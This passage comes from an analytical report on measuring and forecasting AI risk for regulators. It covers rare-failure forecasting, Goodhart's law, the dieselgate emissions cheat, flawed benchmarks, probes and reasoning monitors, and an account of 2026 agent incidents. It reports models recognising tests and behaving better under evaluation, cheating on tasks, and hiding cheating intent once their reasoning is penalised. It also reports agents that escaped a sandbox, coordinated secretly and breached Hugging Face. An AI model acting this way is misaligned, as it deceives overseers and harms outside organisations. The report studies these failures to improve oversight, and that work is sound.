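| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 24% |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 35% |
| 196 days | 1.9-fold | 52% |

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that range by May 2026. Dangerous abilities may also grow faster or slower than the length of the tasks that models can complete. The calculation does not work for percentage scores. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems cannot score 2.8 times higher on that set, so a developer that uses such a score has to forecast how the score will rise.

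Three months is a cautious assumption for testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that closer tests of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If testing took two weeks and the response took three months, the alarm could be set at about 55% of the dangerous level. But a developer that finds something worrying may need more time to consult experts or run a simulated attack with human participants.

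The gap between tests also shortens the warning, because a model may pass the alarm level the day after a test. HSE says audits can likewise be too infrequent to detect rapid change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that nine specify when or how often to evaluate models. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" at several stages before release and at least every six months. If six months passed between tests, and testing and response took another six, a capability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold, so the alarm would have to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level.

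Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. If performance doubles every four months, a sixfold increase takes more than ten months, so the scheduled test would normally come first. The sixfold trigger would add protection only against a sudden jump in performance.

Google can test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its buffer. It can also update a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the alarm was false. But Google does not give the buffer's size, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had changed a threshold because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

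The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "leading indicators" for measurements that take few resources and that developers make during training. These include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A sudden improvement prompts more thorough tests, as does an unexpectedly poor result, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world abilities. These measures change early, but there is little evidence so far that a change in them predicts a dangerous ability a known time later.

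The report also suggests giving partial credit on difficult tasks, which can make a measure change earlier. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step half the time succeeds at the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If it improves to 70% on each step, it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90%, about 35%. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no change during the first improvement, while the score for individual steps would rise by 20 percentage points.

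### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms, which people learn to ignore, can easily outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose that a regulator monitors 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 will fail seriously in the next six months. An indicator raises an alarm for 80% of the systems that will fail and for 10% of those that will not:

| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
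| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are real. The indicator is reasonably accurate, but there are 49 times as many safe systems as unsafe ones, so wrongly flagging a small share of the safe systems produces more alarms than correctly flagging most of the unsafe ones. If only two of the 1,000 systems were going to fail, about one alarm in 63 would be real.

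The alarm is still informative. A system with an alarm has a 14% chance of failing, compared with 2% for the average system and 0.5% for one without an alarm. Whether that justifies a response depends on how burdensome the response is. A regulator could reasonably order further tests on all 114 systems with alarms, but it would have a weak case for taking them off the market.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will confirm about 13 of the 16 real alarms and 10 of the 98 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed alarms will be real. However, a regulator that acts only on confirmed alarms will miss about seven of the 20 failures instead of four. For a catastrophic failure, it might be better to accept the false alarms.

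These calculations also assume that the indicator's accuracy is known. If researchers estimated the 80% from 20 past failures, of which the indicator caught 16, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Most types of serious AI failure have fewer than 20 past cases.

### An indicator that worked only in some organisations

Some researchers simulate cases because there are so few real ones. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, modelled three invented health organisations that use AI agents for tasks such as scheduling and monitoring patients. The small, medium and large organisations started with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively, and all three added more over six months. Prakash and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each organisation under each of several systems of oversight.

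They then tested whether two indicators predicted incidents one month later when there was no central oversight. One was the share of agents that nobody was responsible for. The other was the share operating outside their approved settings. The correlations between each indicator and the next month's rate of incidents were:

| Organisation | Agents without an owner | Agents outside approved settings |
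|---|---|---|
| Small | About 0.42 to 0.43 | About 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Large | About −0.47 to −0.48 | About −0.47 to −0.48 |

In the medium organisation, each indicator accounted for roughly 35% of the variation in the following month's incidents. In the large one, incidents tended to be less frequent after the indicators rose. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the incident rate levelled off there while the indicators kept rising. A regulator that used data from medium-sized hospitals to decide when to raise an alarm could therefore badly misjudge large ones.

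The simulation is weak evidence about real hospitals because Prakash and colleagues assumed the probability of every kind of event, so the results follow from their assumptions. Each run also has only six monthly readings, which give five pairs of one month's indicator and the next month's incidents. If the indicator and incidents both rise over time, they will be correlated even if the indicator gives no warning, so a shared trend may explain some of the positive results. The simulation is more useful as a counterexample, since it shows that a warning that works in one setting can point the wrong way in another, even when the indicators and the kinds of failure stay the same.

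### What a test with no failures can show

Before release, a developer often has no failures to study because its model has passed every test. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n, this is about 5%:

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

If a developer sees no failures in n trials, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of real requests.

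The bound also explains why a count of failures is a poor leading indicator for rare behaviour. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials has about a 61% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, and a version that fails once in a billion trials will almost certainly do so too. The model could therefore become far more dangerous between versions while the count stayed at zero.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

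In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt comes to producing a failure. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse the same request 999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability". They estimate it by sampling many replies, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer. This probability can rise long before anyone sees a failure.

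They found that the most dangerous prompts become more dangerous at a predictable rate as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then for large n:

log Q(n) ≈ −c ÷ n^k

Here c and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous one reaches 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. For 10,000 prompts, the forecast logarithm for the most dangerous prompt is −2.25, which is a probability of about 0.6%. For 100,000 prompts, it is about −1.69, or 2%.

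To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to predict the most dangerous prompt in larger ones, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

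The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other predictions must have been very poor. Forecasts that are too low give the developer false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

In a more realistic but smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. They then predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

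Jones and colleagues also forecast whether instructions for different jobs, such as acting as a health assistant, would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of five percentage points, but by 14 points on questions where none of the test instructions had made the model favour the bad answer. Developers most need forecasts in these cases because they have not yet seen the problem.

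Risk can also add up across many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm. If users send 100,000 requests and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Starting from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The results are promising, but the forecasts cover only growth in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt after release as in the test, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails. They also checked the forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts in the test, and a popular model can receive billions of requests a day. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and tested that company's models. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with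 real requests after release, which would partly account for changing behaviour and could show how much longer a service can run at low risk.

Other methods have different trade-offs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate how often a model would give its worst answers, but developers first have to build an unsafe version of the model. The method also relies on an AI judge, which can overlook harmful answers. OpenAI simulates how people will use a model after release, which makes its prompts more realistic, but the simulation's estimates become less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). A developer who needs both realistic prompts and precise estimates of very rare failures would probably have to combine several methods.

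### When the outcome takes months to appear

After release, a model may already be failing without anyone knowing. A bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer complains. Until then, it can monitor the payments and its fraud detector's scores, but not how often the detector is right.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 online payments made over six months. Solozobov trained a simple fraud detector on the first 30 days. For each of the next five 30-day periods, he measured changes in the payments, in the detector's scores and in its confidence, without using the outcomes. He then altered the data in several ways to see which changes the monitoring would catch.

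The monitoring detected the change in every period when he added noise to three of the 52 payment features, and also when he changed the features and the outcomes together. But when he relabelled a growing share of fraudulent payments as legitimate and changed nothing else, every reading was the same as with no change. By the last period, recorded fraud had fallen from 3.6% to 0.2% of payments. His overall score for the quality of the available evidence, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.29 when he calculated it from the monitoring and 0.008 when he used the outcomes.

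That failure was inevitable because the monitoring used only the payments and the detector's output, and neither had changed. The experiment illustrates a mathematical limit more than it tests a method. The successes are not very surprising either. The added noise pushed one measure far beyond its alarm level, and a subtler change would have been a harder test.

The limit applies to AI models too. A developer that monitors requests might notice a surge in questions about weapons, but not a change in which the same number of people ask the same chemistry questions as before and more of them want to hurt someone. More data about the requests would not help, because the change is in what people do with the answers.

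Solozobov's remedy is to regularly establish the true outcome in some cases. If a developer chose those cases at random, as in Schultzberg's audits, it could detect changes that don't show up in the requests. But if investigators need two months to find out what happened in each case, their results describe the situation two months ago, and the developer has to add those two months to its testing and response time when deciding how early it needs a warning.

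## Whether a measure stays valid once it becomes a target

An indicator that has predicted failures well may stop doing so once a rule depends on it, because people then have a reason to improve the indicator rather than the behaviour it stands for. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart's version is weaker and probably closer to the truth, since some measures stay valid as targets. To judge which ones will, a regulator has to know how the others fail.

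### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest, which they call regressional, occurs whenever a score contains error, because anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky ones. In their simplest model, a score M is the sum of true quality G and noise N. Suppose that quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance. If M and G are measured from their averages, the best estimate of quality for a score of 2 is:

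expected G = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(N)) = 2 × ½ = 1

A score two units above average therefore implies quality only one unit above average. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest refusal rate, that version will probably score lower on fresh prompts. It is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, since ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A regulator could ask for the score on prompts that played no part in choosing the version.

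This reassuring result depends on the bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Suppose that five of 1,000 versions exploit a bug that gives them full marks. A developer who picks at random from the top 100 has a 95% chance of getting a version that doesn't exploit the bug, but one who picks from the top five is certain to get one that does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure further neither helps nor harms the goal, and "strong" when it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies their results to AI training and describes a "benign" case, in which extreme values of the goal outweigh extreme errors and further optimisation still helps.

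The extremal mechanism operates when a score moves outside the range in which anyone has checked it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Higher coverage tends to mean more careful testing in ordinary programs, but an AI agent that maximises coverage can write tests that run every line and check nothing. Past data give little warning of this because they come from programmers who were not trying as hard to raise coverage.

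In the causal mechanism, someone raises the measure without changing what made it informative. Programmers who write many tests have usually thought hard about their code, so tests are a sign of good code. An AI model can produce passing tests without that effort. The same problem would arise if a regulator required long safety reports from every developer because careful developers publish them.

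The adversarial mechanism involves someone who knows the measure and has a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people were breeding the snakes. If the hypothetical developer knew which 2,000 weapons prompts the regulator would use, it could train its model to refuse those prompts and little else. An adversary can also exploit the other three mechanisms, so the four often occur together.

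### How carmakers beat the laboratory test

European regulators limit the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that cars emit, because these gases damage health. Until 2017 they used a laboratory test as a proxy for emissions on the road. A car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, which lasted 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and averaged 34 kilometres an hour, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). These narrow conditions let regulators compare cars fairly, but they also meant that engineers knew exactly when a car had to meet the limit.

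The nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 3 standard of 2000 to 80 under the Euro 6 standard of 2014. Emissions on the road fell much less. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) reports data from portable instruments attached to the exhausts of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. The cars emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit on average, or about 570 milligrams per kilometre, and the worst emitted 25.4 times the limit.

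Much of the excess came in bursts of a few seconds during ordinary driving, such as going uphill or accelerating from a standstill. The best car met the limit, so the necessary technology existed. The fifteen cars were a small, non-random sample, but a sevenfold gap is too large to blame on an unlucky selection.

One explanation was cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, where Franco and colleagues also worked, found suspicious emissions from Volkswagen cars in the United States. Their results led federal and Californian regulators to investigate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted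 up to 40 times the American standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

The software explains only part of the gap. Some manufacturers also exploited loose rules about tyres, the car's weight and which equipment could be off during the test, mainly to lower the official figures for carbon dioxide. A regulator who looked only for illegal software would have missed this. The official figures fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by an estimated 9%.

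### The on-road test and its tolerance

The Commission's scientists had reported the NOx gap in 2011, and a working group was already developing an on-road test when the scandal broke. The test uses portable instruments to measure a car's emissions in real traffic in towns, on rural roads and on motorways. Carmakers used it only for monitoring from January 2016, but since September 2017 new models have had to pass both this test and an improved laboratory test.

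Traffic, weather and portable equipment make the results less precise, so the EU multiplies the laboratory limit by a tolerance, the "conformity factor":

| New diesel models from | Conformity factor | On-road NOx limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114.4 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) explains the first factor as an allowance for measurement uncertainty. But the Commission had initially proposed a limit of 128 milligrams, a factor of 1.6, and the limit rose to 168 milligrams before the rule became law. Some of the tolerance was therefore a political concession. The concession was at least a published number, and the EU later reduced it. ICCT (2016) reported a plan to lower the factor to 1.5 in 2020, so the final figure of 1.43 was slightly stricter than planned.

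The new procedure seems to have worked. The Joint Research Centre tested about 90 cars approved under it, and all met the on-road limits. Most of the older diesel cars it tested had far exceeded their laboratory limits, some by several grams per kilometre. However, it drove the newer cars under the conditions the rules define, which exclude temperatures below −7 °C and aggressive driving, so its results do not show how the cars perform outside those conditions. The European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may now design cars for the on-road test. Authorities can reduce this risk by testing in-use cars under other conditions, and the EU has given outside parties the right to run tests.

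The repair was possible because engineers could measure the outcome, NOx from a moving car, with a device that fits on its tow bar. AI regulators can similarly measure common harms such as fraud, but not catastrophic attacks.

### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark can lose validity even if nobody cheats. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. If it does, the benchmark partly measures memory. Other benchmarks mark some correct answers as wrong. These errors matter little while scores are low, but they become the main source of recorded failures as models approach the maximum score.

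SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It consists of 500 real programming tasks, each graded by software tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create it, published an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected working solutions because the code was not written in a particular way.

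If all 82 were impossible to solve as written, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. OpenAI noted that the best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room below that limit. The audit also found evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official solution can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

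OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

These errors matter beyond coding because OpenAI uses capability measurements to decide which safeguards its models need. A faulty test makes a model look less capable than it is, so a warning may come too late, while contamination makes it look more capable. The two errors could cancel out and produce a plausible score, which would make them harder to notice.

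Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have even cruder faults. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, presumably because the correct response was often to leave the booking unchanged.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some tasks when METR measured the length of task it could complete half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated this length at 11.3 hours if cheated runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, which represents about a year and a half of progress if the length doubles every four months. METR does not consider the figures robust. Neither way of scoring is clearly right, because a model that cheated on a task might also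 have been able to solve it honestly.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because training exposes it to many artificial situations and to text about AI evaluations. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is harmless if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If the model is more careful during tests, every behavioural measure will make it look better than it is.

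Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks that a situation is real, and in 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%

If a later version recognises 95% of the tests, the observed rate falls to about 0.35%. Misbehaviour appears to have fallen sevenfold, although the model behaves as badly as before in real use.

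Behavioural proxies are especially exposed to this problem because they all depend on a model's answers. A model that recognises a test can change its answers, but not the amount of compute used to train it. Capability tests can fail in the same way if a model deliberately underperforms.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied the problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers can detect this awareness most directly when a model mentions it in its written reasoning, so they may miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. A rise could also partly reflect a change in what the model writes down.

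The researchers also trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when they altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested, greater awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models' awareness of the test.

By 2026 the problem had begun to interfere with outside assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document that reports the model's safety tests, describes a brief examination by Apollo Research. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. That decision was reasonable, but a regulator would need to record the lack of an assessment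 as missing evidence rather than a pass.

### Looking inside the model

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, researchers might be able to detect this from its internal workings. One tool is a probe, a simple program that reads the numbers a model computes internally, called activations. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for one kind of example, such as deceptive answers, and low for another.

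Validating a probe means testing it on examples it was not trained on, preferably of a different kind. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on simple honest and dishonest statements, then tested it on more realistic deception. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this inadequate as a defence. If one in 10,000 conversations involved deception, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive conversation it caught.

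A larger difficulty is that researchers need to know which answers are deceptive before they can test the probe, so they usually instruct a model to lie or train one to hide something. The probe may recognise these staged lies but miss lies that a model tells without such instruction or training. It might also respond to the topic of deception, and so flag a model that is writing a crime novel.

Researchers can learn more by changing a model's activations than by only observing them. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. This is better evidence than a correlation because it indicates that the patterns influence behaviour. But suppressing them may also have disturbed other processing in the model, so the new rate of misbehaviour may not match the rate in real use.

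Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, and evaluators can find plans in it that the final answer doesn't show. To check how complete it is, researchers can add a hint to a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Incriminating reasoning is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but its absence is weak evidence that there isn't one. Reasoning is probably more revealing on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down its intermediate steps.

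Both measurements could also become targets. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this kind of evasion in written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention.

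A developer can also spoil a probe's measurements indirectly by retraining a model until the probe stops flagging it, since this selects for versions whose problems the probe misses. To avoid this, the developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only for occasional checks. The developer would lose a possible way to make the model safer but would be more likely to notice if it was unsafe. A legal pass mark for probe results would encourage developers to retrain their models until they pass, so regulators have reason to use the results as grounds for investigation rather than as a condition of sale.

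Written reasoning may become less useful even without such a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that people could learn less about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

### What the defences cost

Evaluators can keep test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, and replace them regularly. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for why replacement is necessary. They model a question's usefulness for telling leading models apart as:

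usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a function that peaks at zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches what the best models can do. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers can fully anticipate. As models improve and questions leak, a fixed test becomes less useful, and its owner has to pay increasingly scarce experts to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang assume this formula and do not fit it to data. Their figures on experts' pay come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, but the basic argument does not depend on those figures.

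Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to criticise. The engineers who found the faults in SWE-bench Verified could read its tests, just as critics of New York's hiring law could read the city's formula. Esposito and Zhang therefore argue that evaluators should protect the questions while they are in use but make the procedures for writing and scoring them public. Evaluators could also publish questions once they retire them, but outsiders would then find any mistakes only after regulators had relied on the scores.

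Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose several older models average 70% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones. An evaluator might conclude that the new questions are harder and add ten points to later models' scores on them. But if the older models had seen the old questions in training, the two sets might be equally hard, and the adjustment would then inflate every later model's score.

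Tests drawn from real use resemble the on-road emissions test. An evaluator replays or samples actual requests, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. This sacrifices some privacy, and it makes developers hard to compare because their users differ. If one request in 1,000 is hostile at one company and one in 100 at another, and both companies' models answer 5% of hostile requests, the first company's model will give five harmful answers per 100,000 requests and the second company's will give 50. A regulator could adjust for the mix of requests, but it would need a reliable way to identify the hostile ones. Real requests also include few serious attempts to cause a catastrophe, so evaluators would still have to invent those.

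*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together, partly because this makes gaming harder. This helps only if the metrics fail for different reasons. Three refusal benchmarks would all mislead a regulator if the model recognised them as tests. A refusal benchmark, a probe and a count of confirmed misuse would be less likely to fail together, though each has its own weaknesses. The regulator would lose the convenience of a single ranking and have to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results. Averaging them would be a mistake because it would hide the conflict, which may be the best evidence that one measure has stopped working.

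On-road instruments exposed the failings of the laboratory test before any car's approval depended on road results. Once approval did depend on them, regulators had to worry that carmakers would design cars to pass the road test too. An AI regulator could similarly keep one measure out of its rules and use it only to decide whom to investigate. Developers would have little reason to train their models to do well on it, but they would lose some legal certainty, since a model could pass every published test and still be investigated.

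## What the measurements showed before the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents taking cyber security tests attacked real organisations on several occasions. Developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had measured the hacking skills of such models beforehand. The incidents are therefore a chance to check how much warning those measurements gave.

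Most measurements concerned capability, which is what a model can do. To measure it, evaluators switch off safeguards, give the model plenty of time and look for its best performance, because a single success can show that it has an ability. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as how often an agent attacks systems outside its assigned task. It can change with the instructions, the task's difficulty and the safeguards. Evaluators also need a test environment that keeps agents away from real systems and gives them tasks they can solve as intended.

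Suppose that an agent tries to leave its task in 10% of runs, that it has the skill to break into a real system in half of those cases, and that the environment has a gap it can use in 1% of them. The chance of an intrusion is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.05% per run, or about 39% over 1,000 independent runs. If someone connects the environment to the internet by mistake, the last figure rises to 100%, and one run in 20 ends in an intrusion. The model's capability score is the same in both cases. (Real agents are harder to model, because more capable ones are also better at finding gaps.)

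### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Capability tests had shown more than two months earlier that models could attack company networks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. AISI considered the gains shown by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April to be among the largest it had seen.

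OpenAI first placed a model at its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", several weeks after the breach. The level is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a forthcoming model. Other models had carried out the breach.

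Those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents looked for the answers online instead, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They escaped their isolated environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

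OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs and restarted the cyber tests two days later.

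These signals came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach began. When another alert came on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day, so even six days would have been long enough to respond. The signals were also on the causal path to the breach, since an agent has to reach the internet before it can attack another company. They met most of the conditions for a useful leading indicator, although nobody could have shown from past cases how often such signals precede a breach.

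OpenAI repaired the service after the last warning sign, so Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) oversimplifies a little when it emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on the signs. But the repairs closed the gaps that agents had used without addressing the agents' tendency to look for gaps. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted. The managers responsible for incidents had not yet understood the significance of the message board, though another team had seen an agent use it six weeks earlier.

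OpenAI also had the data for a propensity measure but analysed them only afterwards. When it reviewed the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common. A monitor that counted messages without grading them by severity would have missed the change.

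Outside evidence on propensity was mixed. In December 2025, AISI said that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By May 2026, METR had found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. That warning was relevant because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to cheat.

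The test was also unsound. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before July and removed them, or at least watched the agents working on them.

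The breach depended on whether OpenAI's agents were able to attack a real company, whether they would do so, and whether the barriers around them would hold. The capability scores gave early notice of the first, but OpenAI could not have used them to predict the other two. AISI had published a benchmark in March for testing whether agents can break out of isolated environments, according to AISI's *Blog*. A general benchmark of this kind could have alerted OpenAI to the risk, but OpenAI would have had to test its own environment to find the gaps in it.

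### Intrusions that came to light late

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Its agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, and staff investigating that breach found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

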